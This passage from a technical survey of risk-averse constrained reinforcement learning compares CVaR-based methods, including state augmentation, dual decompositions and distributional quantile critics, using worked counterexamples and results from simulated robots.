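*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses the safe order, maximising over the threshold on the outside, then minimising over λ, then maximising over the policy. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, each defined by optimising over a threshold as in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Lee and colleagues criticise the relaxation of Chow and colleagues for having no proven relation to the original problem, and they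 prove that their own has no duality gap. The main condition is that the best threshold lies in a range where, for every value, some policy meets the limit with room to spare. If the policy is a neural network, a small gap remains, which depends on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy.

In practice nobody knows that range beforehand, so the algorithm searches over all thresholds and may find only an approximate solution. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the gap also vanishes without conditions when λ comes first. The one-step problem suggests it does not, because if the agent faces the same choice at every step, their version of CVaR takes the same values and leaves the same kind of gap.

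Their version, however, applies CVaR to individual steps rather than whole episodes. It pools the steps of all episodes, with less weight on later steps, and averages the worst fraction α of them. For a fixed threshold, each step's contribution depends only on that step, so the policy does not need to track accumulated cost. But the limit does not account for how costs cluster within episodes.

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each violation costs 1. One policy has 100 violations in every tenth episode and none in the others, while a second has ten in every episode. Without discounting, both have a per-step CVaR of 0.1 at α = 0.1, because violations make up 1% of steps under each policy. Their whole-episode CVaRs are 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

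If each step costs 0 or 1 and a share q of steps are violations, per-step CVaR is q/α, up to a maximum of 1, so any limit below 1 amounts to a limit on the average cost. Per-step CVaR is more useful for a continuous quantity such as speed, where limiting it restrains the highest speeds. Lee and colleagues argue that it also stays sensitive to bad events late in an episode, which barely affect a discounted total.

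They tested the method on simulated robots, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, as the inner solver. In four navigation tasks, where the cost at each step was 0 or 1, the average episode cost was zero, compared with 38 to 207 for unconstrained PPO. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task and by roughly a third in two others, and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the fourth. Each result is the mean of only ten episodes, and a policy with a 10% chance of a bad episode would have none in ten episodes about 35% of the time. In the speed tasks, the learned threshold matched the intended upper quantile of the robot's speed over 100 test episodes.

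The same order of optimisation should work for whole-episode CVaR if the state includes the remaining threshold, because the overshoot is then also a sum of per-step terms.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

The search over ν disappears if the designer simply picks a threshold. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise the agent only in episodes that exceed a fixed amount m. The version meant for CVaR uses λ times the charge of Muni and colleagues, with ν fixed at m, so the agent maximises

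$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-m)_+\big].$$

They prove that for every λ > 0, the resulting policy is also the best one subject to an average overshoot of at most some β. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it contains no tail fraction and its threshold need not be the VaR. It does imply a bound, because any threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives at least the true CVaR:

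$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le m+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 with m = 20, the average overshoot would have to be at most 0.5.

The theorem also gives the β that results from a chosen λ, whereas a designer needs to find a λ that gives the required β. Jiang and colleagues show that β is at most the reward lost by forbidding all violations, divided by λ, so a large enough λ always brings β within the required limit. But β can jump as λ changes. In the one-step problem with m = 0, β drops from 100 to 0 as λ passes 0.1, and the useful value of 2.5 occurs only at the tie, where λ is exactly 0.1.

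Their training schedule starts with a chosen λ and never raises it. Whenever the highest cost in a recent group of episodes is below m, the schedule multiplies λ by 0.95, until λ reaches a set minimum. The earlier version of the work, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each environment.

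Jiang and colleagues compared their actor-critic method with WCSAC on a simulated motorway merge, averaging over five runs. They describe their results as marginally better in both reward and expected cost, but in the conclusion of the 2023 version they call the two methods similar. The comparison measures average cost, so it does not show which method controls the tail better.

### Aiming at every episode

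Sauté RL sets the threshold to the limit d and tries to keep every episode within it. The state includes the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls with each cost. Once the budget drops below zero, a fixed penalty n replaces the reward at every later step. The method has no ν or λ to learn, and because it changes only the environment, any standard algorithm can train the policy.

Sootla and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation holds for any finite n and that the optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty as n grows. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with finite expected cost meets the limit with probability 1. Such a policy meets a CVaR limit of d at every tail fraction, but it may earn less reward than a CVaR limit would allow. In the one-step problem, for example, it could never take the risky action.

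On a simulated pendulum with a budget of 30, no test episode exceeded the limit with any of three underlying algorithms. Five training runs were tested for 100 episodes each. This is good evidence that the policies stay within the limit, but it doesn't show that they do so with probability 1. A policy that exceeds the limit in 0.6% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 500 episodes without exceeding it.

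Sootla and colleagues found direct evidence, using a double pendulum, that including the budget in the state helps. When they removed it but kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed the task considerably worse. They also started each training episode with a random budget between 5 and 100, which produced a single policy that worked at budgets of both 40 and 80.

In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal next to an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 20. Without any constraint, its average cost during training was about 16, so it would already have met a limit of 20 on the average, even though the 90% quantile was 52. Sauté RL brought the average down to 0.19 and the 99% quantile to zero, so all of the remaining cost fell in the worst 1% of episodes. Those episodes averaged 19, just inside the budget, though some still exceeded it.

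Sootla and colleagues also ran a CVaR method with α = 0.01 on this task. Its reward was slightly higher (2.90 against 2.77), but its 99% quantile was 33, so its CVaR was at least 33. This baseline was a Lagrangian method that used a CVaR estimate from sampled episodes in place of the average cost. Its policy did not take the accumulated cost as an input, so the result does not show how Chow and colleagues' augmented method would have performed.

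## Can the state carry a risk level instead of the accumulated cost?

A remaining threshold has the units of cost, so its range differs from task to task, and each tail fraction needs its own search for ν. A risk level looks more convenient because it is a number y between 0 and 1, so the same grid of values works for every task. It starts at α and changes during the episode, and a single policy seemed able to cover all tail fractions, with only the starting value changing.

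Gagne and Dayan's problem showed that the risk level must change during an episode. A second way of writing CVaR gives a general rule for updating the level.

### CVaR as an adversary

Imagine an adversary who reweights the possible episodes to make the average cost as high as possible. The weights ξ must average 1, and none may exceed 1/α. The highest average the adversary can reach is the CVaR:

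$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\substack{0\le\xi\le1/\alpha\\ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1}}\mathbb{E}[\xi\,C].$$

At α = 0.1, the adversary can make an episode at most ten times as likely. Its best plan is to give the worst tenth of episodes a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0, so the weighted average equals the average of the worst tenth. This worst-case reweighting is the dual form of CVaR, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is the primal form.

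The adversary can also work one step at a time. Suppose the risk level is y, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′), and the adversary gives that state the weight ξ(s′), now at most 1/y. If Z is the cost still to come after this step, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_y(Z)=\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\,\xi(s')}(Z\mid s').$$

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of this rule, which Pflug and Pichler published in 2016. The new risk level, yξ(s′), is the share of the episodes arriving at s′ that belong to the tail of the whole distribution. The levels of the possible next states therefore average y. In Gagne and Dayan's problem, the adversary gives the state where the choice is made a weight of 10, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1, as it must for the answer to be correct.

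Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used the rule to search for policies. Their value iteration keeps a value V for every state and risk level. In terms of costs, it repeats the update

$$V(s,y)\leftarrow\min_a\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\big[c(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',y\,\xi(s'))\big].$$

The agent starts at y = α, takes the minimising action, and multiplies y by the weight of the next state. Many later algorithms used this scheme, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

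### The order of min and max

Hau and colleagues showed that this value iteration can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is. Their counterexample has α = 0.5, a single decision, and rewards of −50, 100, 0 and 10. Subtracting each reward from 100 gives costs of 150, 0, 100 and 90.

An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the cost is always 90. If the agent takes the sure cost, every episode in the worse half costs 100, so CVaR is 100. If it gambles, the worse half contains costs of 150 and 90, and CVaR is 114. Choosing at random between the two does no better than the sure cost, so the best achievable CVaR is 100, or 0 in the original rewards. The dynamic program returns 96, or 4 in rewards.

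To see where 96 comes from, let y be the risk level in the first state. The level in the second must then be 1 − y, so that the two average 0.5. For each action, the reweighted average cost is

$$\text{sure: } 90+10y,\qquad \text{gamble: } \min(90+60y,\;150-90y).$$

The adversary's best choice is y = 1 against the sure cost, which gives 100, and y = 0.4 against the gamble, which gives 114. But the program chooses the lower-cost action separately at each y before finding the worst y. It chooses the gamble at y = 1 and the sure cost at y = 0.4, so the worst y is 0.6, where both actions give 96.

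No real policy can switch like this. Every episode that reaches the first state has the same history, so the agent must settle on one rule, and the tail then follows from that rule. In symbols, with J for the reweighted average cost,

$$\min_\pi\max_\xi J(\pi,\xi)\;\ge\;\max_\xi\min_\pi J(\pi,\xi).$$

The left side is the true optimum and the right side is the value the program computes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues assumed the two were equal. When they differ, the program's value is too low, which is dangerous for a safety limit. In this example, a CVaR limit of 98 would look achievable although no policy can meet it.

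The program can also choose a bad policy. Hau and colleagues' second example again has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. With costs equal to 600 minus the reward, the second state always costs 400. The first offers three options:

- a sure cost of 600
- a cautious gamble, which costs 700 or 200 with equal probability
- a bold gamble, which costs 1,200 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

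The cautious gamble is best, with a CVaR of 550, but the program does not select it at any risk level. It reports 500 and picks one of the other two, which both have a true CVaR of 600. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

The decomposition still gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, because there is no optimisation over policies to reorder. Methods that carry the accumulated cost are unaffected, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises over ν, and the minimisations over ν and over policies can be done in either order.

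VaR avoids this problem for the same reason. A dynamic program can divide α, the permitted probability of exceeding the VaR, among the next states, and finding the division that gives the lowest VaR is also a minimisation. Hau and colleagues prove that this dynamic program finds the best policy, including over many steps. The state can therefore carry a risk level when the limit is a chance constraint.

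### Risk levels that contradict each other

When a policy depends on the risk level, the value the dynamic program assigns to it can differ from the CVaR it actually produces. Godbout and Durand study this difference, which they call the evaluation gap. In terms of costs, the program's value can be lower than the policy's actual CVaR but never higher.

They trace the gap to three requirements on the risk levels along an episode. The final level must match the episode's place in the true tail, with 1 for an episode fully inside and 0 for one outside. At every step, the levels of the possible next states must average to the current level. At each level, the policy must prescribe the action that the agent took. For deterministic policies in finite problems, they prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting meets all three requirements.

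In the three-option example, value iteration produces a policy that takes the bold gamble when y is above 0.5 and the sure cost otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, the agent reaches the choice with y still at 0.5 and accepts the cost of 600. The episodes that reach the choice then make up the entire worse half, so their level should have been 1, but at level 1 the policy would have gambled. No assignment of levels is consistent with this policy, and value iteration gives a CVaR of 500 when the policy's true CVaR is 600.

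A different policy on the same states and levels has no gap. It takes the cautious gamble when y is at least 0.5 and the sure cost when y is lower. The program correctly values this policy at 550, the best possible result, but value iteration does not select it because 500 appears better.

In the same example, no single policy is optimal for every tail fraction. The table gives the CVaR of each option, with the best in bold.

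| Starting α | Sure cost | Cautious gamble | Bold gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **600** | 700 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 600 | **550** | 600 |
| 0.75 | 533 | 500 | **467** |

For all three starting values, the correct risk level at the choice is 0.5. At α = 0.25, half of the episodes with the sure cost fill the worst quarter. At α = 0.5, the tail contains the cautious gambles that cost 700, which are half of all cautious gambles. At α = 0.75, the tail contains the quarter of bold gambles that cost 1,200 and a third of those that cost nothing, which together are half of all bold gambles. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level must act the same way in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two. The remaining threshold distinguishes the cases, since the best ν is 600, 400 and 0 respectively.

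Godbout and Durand recommend looking for a policy for one starting level. This removes the conflict between tail fractions, but the gap at α = 0.5 shows that it isn't enough. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent based on risk levels with no gap, and whether anyone can detect a gap without first computing the true tail. They still see practical value in the risk level's bounded range. Serving many tail fractions with one network was less of an advantage than it seemed, because Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent already did this by changing its starting stock.

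### Giving the network a fixed α

Some deep-learning methods also give the policy a number between 0 and 1, but they don't update it from step to step. Tang and colleagues give α to both the actor and the critic. During training, they draw a new α at the start of each episode and hold it fixed until the end. In every state, the actor is trained to improve the CVaR of the future return at that α.

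The problem with this method is time inconsistency. Applying α = 0.5 afresh at the choice gives the cautious gamble a CVaR of 700 and the other two options 600, so the agent rejects the option that is best for the whole episode. The network could represent the right policy, but its training objective favors a different one. It also has no input for past costs. The swapped min and max cannot affect this method, because it doesn't use the dual decomposition. The conflict in the table doesn't affect it either, because the network still receives 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 as input when it reaches the choice.

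The risk-level input does control how cautious the policy is. In simulated left turns across traffic, one trained network collided in none of 100 trials at α = 0.3 or below, 2% at α = 0.6 and 15% at α = 1. Very small values could make the policy too cautious. In a merging task with faster or denser traffic than in training, the policy completed only 1% to 7% of merges at α = 0.02. At α = 0.6 it completed 70% to 94%, with collisions in at most 2% of trials.

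The result at α = 1 is odd. The objective there is just the average return. DDPG, the standard actor-critic method that Tang and colleagues extended, also maximizes average return, yet it had no collisions in the same left-turn task. A single network trained for every α may perform poorly at some values.

### Giving the network a cost quantile level

In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the policy sees a level based on past cost. This level ranks the cost so far against the costs the agent has usually accumulated when it reaches that state. A level of 0.9 means that 90% of arrivals have cost that much or less. In the earlier two-step example, first costs of 0 and 8 have levels of 0.5 and 1, so the policy can respond to them differently.

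This is accumulated cost on a bounded scale, and the objections to the dual decomposition do not reach it. The advantage over a policy without memory can be large. In a ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15, Yang, Jin and colleagues compared the best average rewards by brute-force search:

| Limit applies to | Current state only | State and quantile level |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 15.00 | 15.00 |
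| Worst 50% | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

In another small problem, the probability that a trained policy chose the costlier action fell steadily as its extra input, the quantile level, rose under a limit on the worst 10%, but hardly changed under a limit on the average.

The difficulties arise in training. To give the learner a signal at every state, the algorithm replaces the whole-episode limit with a separate limit in each state, which applies to the cost so far plus an upper quantile of the future cost. These limits rely on an inequality that allows for the worst possible combination of past and future costs, so they can be stricter than necessary. Yang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be suboptimal.

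Their tests on two simulated robots are consistent with that. They set a cost limit of 25 for the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of episodes and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. Their method met the limit in all six cases, while WCSAC exceeded it in five. But their method earned less reward than WCSAC in every case and negative reward in five, so much of its safety may have come from not pursuing the task. With the limit on the worst 10%, the car-like robot had a tail cost of 13.0 and a reward of −28.8 under their method, and a tail cost of 46.2 and a reward of 5.1 under WCSAC.

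The quantile level is also harder to obtain than the accumulated cost, which the agent can add up. The level depends on the current policy, so the same cost can have a different level after each update. A critic has to learn the distribution of past costs in a form that the algorithm can invert to get the level of a given cost. Yang, Jin and colleagues use two such forms. One spreads the costs evenly between two values, and the other follows half a cosine wave. Both are symmetric, so neither can represent a state in which 90% of arrivals have accumulated no cost and the other 10% have accumulated a cost of 100.

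## How does a critic learn cost quantiles, and what do they measure?

Yang, Jin and colleagues' critic assumes a shape for the cost distribution. Many distributional critics avoid this assumption by predicting a list of quantiles of the cost-to-go, which is the discounted cost still to come from a given state and action.

### A Bellman equation for whole distributions

Let Z(x, a) be the random cost-to-go after action a in state x. (The letter s still stands for the remaining threshold.) For a fixed policy,

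$$Z(x,a)\overset{D}{=}c+\gamma Z(x',a').$$

The D means both sides have the same distribution. To compute the right side, take the distribution for each possible next state and action, multiply its costs by γ, add the current step's cost c, and mix the results according to the probabilities of those states and actions.

For a fixed policy, learning the full cost distribution avoids the problem that CVaR can't be computed step by step. In Gagne and Dayan's problem, an agent that always gambles has a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1 once it reaches the choice. Including the 90% of episodes that never reach it, which cost 0, gives costs of 0, 1 and 4 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The worst tenth averages 1.3, which is the correct CVaR. This number can be computed from the cost distributions of the two next states, but not from their CVaRs of 0 and 4 alone.

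Repeating the update makes the predictions converge to the true distributions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier proof that each update shrinks the Wasserstein distance between any two sets of predictions by at least the factor γ. In its simplest form, this distance is the average gap between two quantile functions. The guarantee does not hold when training also changes the policy, since two policies with the same average cost can have very different cost distributions.

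### Why the quantile loss finds a quantile

An earlier agent, C51, fixed a list of possible returns and learned their probabilities, so its designers had to know the range of returns in advance. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues did the reverse. Their network outputs N values, each standing for 1/N of the probability, and training moves the values. The i-th value replaces all the quantiles between levels (i − 1)/N and i/N. The single number closest to them on average is the one in the middle, so its level is

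$$\tau_i=\frac{i-0.5}{N}.$$

With N = 16, the levels are 1/32, 3/32 and so on up to 31/32.

The quantile regression loss compares a prediction q with a sampled cost z:

$$\rho_\tau(z-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(z-q) & \text{if } z\ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-z) & \text{if } z<q.\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, predicting 1 too little has nine times the penalty of predicting 1 too much. (The formula in the 2017 paper gives these weights, but the sentence before it swaps them.)

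Suppose q rises by a small amount ε. Every sample above q then contributes τε less to the loss, and every sample below it contributes (1 − τ)ε more. If F(q) is the share of samples below q, the average loss changes by

$$\varepsilon\big[(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau(1-F(q))\big]=\varepsilon\,[F(q)-\tau].$$

As q increases, the average loss falls while F(q) is less than τ and rises once F(q) exceeds τ, so its minimum is at the τ-quantile. For the policy with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the average loss at τ = 0.95 is 9.5 for q = 0 and 4.5 for q = 100, so the best prediction is 100. At τ = 0.85, the losses are 8.5 and 13.5, so the best prediction is 0.

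Quantile regression turns out to be the Rockafellar–Uryasev minimisation in another form. A little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_{1-\alpha}(C-\nu)]=\alpha\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)_+]-\mathbb{E}[C]\Big),$$

and E[C] does not depend on ν, so both expressions have the same minimiser, the VaR.

A critic has no samples of the full cost-to-go, so it builds targets from its own predictions. After a transition with cost c, it multiplies each quantile it predicts for the next state and action by γ and adds c to get one target. Training compares every target with every current prediction, which makes 256 comparisons when N = 16. In the simplest version, the prediction at level τ rises by τ times the step size when a target is at or above it and falls by (1 − τ) times the step size when a target is below it.

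The quantile loss has unbiased sample gradients, whereas minimising the Wasserstein distance directly from samples would give biased results. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that the Bellman update still converges to a single solution when each round reduces the distributions to N quantiles. That solution can differ from the true quantiles because every reduction discards detail. In a small grid world, they trained 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes, and the prediction for the starting state approached the distribution of 1,000 simulated returns. Their error measure averages over all quantiles, so it can be small even if the tail is wrong.

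### Rounding off the loss

The quantile loss has a kink at zero, so updates do not shrink as a prediction gets close to its target. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues suspected that this could hamper neural networks, so they also tried a Huber version, which is quadratic for errors up to κ and linear beyond. In the scaling that later work uses, with u = z − q,

$$\rho^{\kappa}_{\tau}(u)=\begin{cases}w\,u^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |u|\le\kappa\\ w\,(|u|-\kappa/2) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

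where w is τ for u ≥ 0 and 1 − τ for u < 0. On 57 Atari games, the median score was 211% of the human level with this loss and 199% with the original one.

With the Huber loss, the minimiser is no longer exactly a quantile. Suppose the cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and κ = 1. The 0.95- and 0.85-quantiles are 1 and 0, but minimising the Huber loss gives 0.68 and 0.39. If the rare cost is 100 instead of 1, the quantiles are 100 and 0 and the Huber loss gives 99.5 and 0.6, so the distortion matters mainly when costs are not much larger than κ. Yang and colleagues, who use the Huber loss with κ = 1 in a version of WCSAC, acknowledge that it may bias the cost distribution and leave the size of the bias to later work.

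### Making the level an input

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed list with a network that takes the level τ as input and outputs the quantile at that level. The network computes 64 cosines of multiples of τ, passes them through a learned layer, and multiplies the result element by element with its internal representation of the state. Each training step draws one set of random levels for the predictions and another for the targets, then applies the Huber loss to every prediction-target pair. On six Atari games, eight levels in each set gave most of the long-term benefit.

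The precision of such a network depends on its size and training rather than on N, but Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues left open whether the convergence proof for fixed levels extends to it.

### Reading CVaR from the quantiles

CVaR is the average of the quantiles above level 1 − α, so a critic with N fixed levels can average its αN largest values, rounding αN up if necessary. One of Tetteh and Fleming's controllers uses 16 quantiles with α = 0.25 and averages the largest four. Yang and colleagues use an implicit network, draw random levels between 1 − α and 1, and average the outputs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same, but uses α to denote the confidence level.

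With few quantiles, the CVaR estimate is coarse even if every quantile is exact. For the policy with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, the top four of 16 quantiles are 0, 0, 100 and 100. Their average is 50, while the true CVaR at α = 0.25 is 40. If only 3% of episodes have that cost, all 16 quantiles are 0 and the estimate is 0, although the true CVaR is 12. Limited data adds further error.

A larger difficulty is that the critic estimates the CVaR of the discounted cost-to-go from one state and action, while the limit applies to the CVaR of the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the two are not interchangeable, and they can differ greatly even when the critic makes no errors.

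### The cost already incurred is missing

The two-step example from earlier has a first cost of 0 or 8, followed by a choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the critic's CVaR for the sure cost is 4. The worst half of the gamble's distribution consists of a cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 0 with probability 0.4, so the gamble's CVaR is also 0.1 × 20 / 0.5 = 4.

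A perfect critic therefore assigns the two options the same value whatever the first cost was, although the better choice for the whole episode depends on that cost. The predicted distributions contain the information needed to make that choice, but the agent has to combine them with the remaining threshold before reducing them to one number.

### Averaging over states understates the tail

To update the Lagrange multiplier, an algorithm compares a single number with the limit. Averaging a critic's CVaRs over states gives such a number, but it can be lower than the whole-episode CVaR. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state where the cost is always 0 and the other half in a state where it is always 100. At α = 0.5, the whole-episode CVaR is 100, but the two states have CVaRs of 0 and 100, which average 50.

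The average can never be too high. Let X be the random starting state and ν* the threshold that minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for all episodes together. Any threshold gives at least the true CVaR, so for every starting state x,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid X=x)\le \nu^*+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu^*)_+\mid X=x\big].$$

Averaging both sides over the starting states turns the right side into the expression for all episodes, which equals the whole-episode CVaR at ν*:

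$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid X)\big]\le\nu^*+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu^*)_+\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

The two are equal only if the same threshold is best for every starting state. In the example, the best threshold is 0 for one state and 100 for the other.

Averaging the CVaRs of individual starting states can understate the whole-episode CVaR by a factor of 1/α. Suppose a tenth of starting states always lead to a cost of 100 and the rest to none. At α = 0.1, the average of the CVaRs is 10, the same as the mean cost, while the whole-episode CVaR is 100. With nonnegative costs, the factor cannot be larger than 1/α, because the average is at least the mean cost, which is at least α times the whole-episode CVaR. Starting states differ in practice. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, every reset creates a new layout of obstacles, and some layouts are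 presumably much harder than others.

In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) define the CVaR of rewards in their constraint as the average, over starting states, of the CVaR from each state. This average is a legitimate measure of how much outcomes vary once the starting state is known, but a policy that fails badly from one in ten starting states could still satisfy the constraint.

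Pooling the predicted quantiles from many starting states into one list and averaging the top α fraction avoids the mistake if the critic is accurate. In the two-state example, this gives 100.

### Discounting changes which costs matter

With γ = 0.99, 25 consecutive violations with a cost of 1 each have a discounted sum of about 22.2 if they begin at the first step and about 0.003 if they begin at step 900. The undiscounted episode cost is 25 in both cases.

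Some papers define the goal itself with discounting. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), for instance, optimises the static CVaR of the cumulative discounted cost. Others start from an undiscounted limit on episode cost and convert it. Yang and colleagues assume that an episode with a total cost of d has the same cost, d/T, at each of its T steps. The discounted sum of those costs is

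$$d_\gamma=\frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t=\frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the converted limit is 2.5.

When costs are discounted from the start of the episode, this limit is too strict for early costs and far too loose for late ones. The 25 early violations meet the original limit exactly, but their discounted sum is almost nine times the converted limit. A policy that commits no violations until about step 370 and then one at every remaining step would have a discounted cost just under 2.5, but an episode cost of about 630.

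Conversion also distorts the tail when costs are spread evenly on average. Suppose each step has an independent 2.5% chance of a violation. The episode cost then averages 25, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 1.4 times the average. The discounted cost averages 2.5, but its CVaR is about 1.9 times the average, because it depends mostly on the first hundred or so steps and random variation averages out less over so few steps. A conversion that is right for the mean is therefore too strict for CVaR here.

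Yang and colleagues concede that equal costs are unrealistic and that episodes often have no cost early on. They still expect the conversion to be roughly right, because their algorithm applies the limit from every stored state, not only the initial one. For example, a violation at step 900 is barely discounted when measured from a state at step 899.

### Replayed states are not new episodes

WCSAC learns from a replay buffer of past transitions, many of them collected under earlier policies. Its multiplier update averages the critic's CVaR over states drawn from this buffer, although the constraint applies to whole episodes, measured from their starting states. Yang and colleagues argue that buffer states can replace starting states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as a starting state. They also say that the influence of old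 policies fades during training and that the substitution works well in practice even when neither condition holds.

Averaging the critic's CVaR over all visited states makes late costs visible, but it also weights a danger by how long it lasts. Suppose a robot must pass through a hazardous area in the first 100 of 1,000 steps, and the critic's CVaR is 20 during those steps and 0 afterwards. The average is 2, below the converted limit of 2.5, so the multiplier falls even though the estimate at the start of the episode is eight times the limit.

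The choice of training data can also change the estimate for a single state. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each critic batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest costs. If the rest of the batch is a random sample of the whole buffer, those transitions make up about 33% of the training data instead of 10%. When the same state and action only sometimes leads to a high cost, the critic then overestimates the probability of that cost, unless the loss corrects for the sampling.

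### Choosing the lowest CVaR at every step

With a critic that predicts distributions, an agent can simply choose the action with the best CVaR in every state. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues proposed this rule for returns and also used it to choose the next action in the Bellman target. On six Atari games, they found that training with α = 0.1 raised the average score in two games and lowered it in two others, and they could not fully explain why. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that actor-critic methods such as Tang and colleagues' work similarly when they train the actor to improve the critic's CVaR.

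Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that the rule is not guaranteed to find the best policy for either whole-episode CVaR or nested CVaR, even though it applies α afresh at each step, as nested CVaR does. It can fail even if the best policy needs no memory. Their proof uses two small problems, one for each kind of CVaR, and combines them into a single problem where the rule fails for both.

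An agent chooses between two roads. On either road, the episode ends without cost with probability 0.7. Otherwise, an agent on road A chooses between a sure cost of 9 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3. An agent on road B has no further choice and has a cost of 12 with probability 0.3. With α = 0.2, the possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Whole-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
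| Road A, gamble | **4.5** | 10 |
| Road A, sure cost | 9 | **9** |
| Road B | 5.4 | 12 |

At the second choice on road A, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes all cost 10, so the rule selects the sure cost of 9. Road A then costs 9 in 30% of episodes and has a CVaR of 9. For road B, the critic correctly predicts a 0.09 probability of a cost of 12, which gives a CVaR of 5.4. The rule chooses road B, which is not the best plan in either column, because it evaluates later choices as nested CVaR does but compares the roads by their full cost distributions.

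Lim and Malik found the same excessive caution in a task with three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. When α is above about 0.63, the best fixed policy takes the riskier reward every time, because independent fluctuations partly cancel over three steps. But at the last step, the rule is applied to only one reward, so it selects the safer option for any α below about 0.83.

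### Lim and Malik's tracking variable

Their remedy is to follow the remaining threshold s while keeping an ordinary distributional critic. Stated for costs, the agent chooses its first action by the lowest CVaR and sets s to the predicted VaR for that action. After each cost c, the threshold becomes (s − c)/γ as before. From then on, the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected overshoot, which it computes from the N predicted quantiles qᵢ:

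$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(q_i(x,a)-s\big)_+.$$

Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in the Bellman target, so the replay buffer has to store s with every transition. The method follows the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the critic has already learned the policy's distributions.

Training may not get there, because it has the same problem with local minima as the search for ν. On road A, a critic that predicts the outcome of the gamble gives a VaR of 0. With s = 0, the expected overshoot is 3 for the gamble and 9 for the sure cost, so the agent gambles and the prediction is correct. A critic that predicts the sure cost gives a VaR of 9. With s = 9, the expected overshoot is 0.3 for the gamble and 0 for the sure cost, so the agent takes the sure cost and this prediction is also correct, but the CVaR is 9 instead of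 4.5.

Lim and Malik do not prove that their method converges, though it did converge to the best policy in simple problems where they knew that policy. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the missing proof and the method's use of the learned distribution to set the threshold, which lets errors in one affect the other. Stored thresholds also become outdated as the policy changes.

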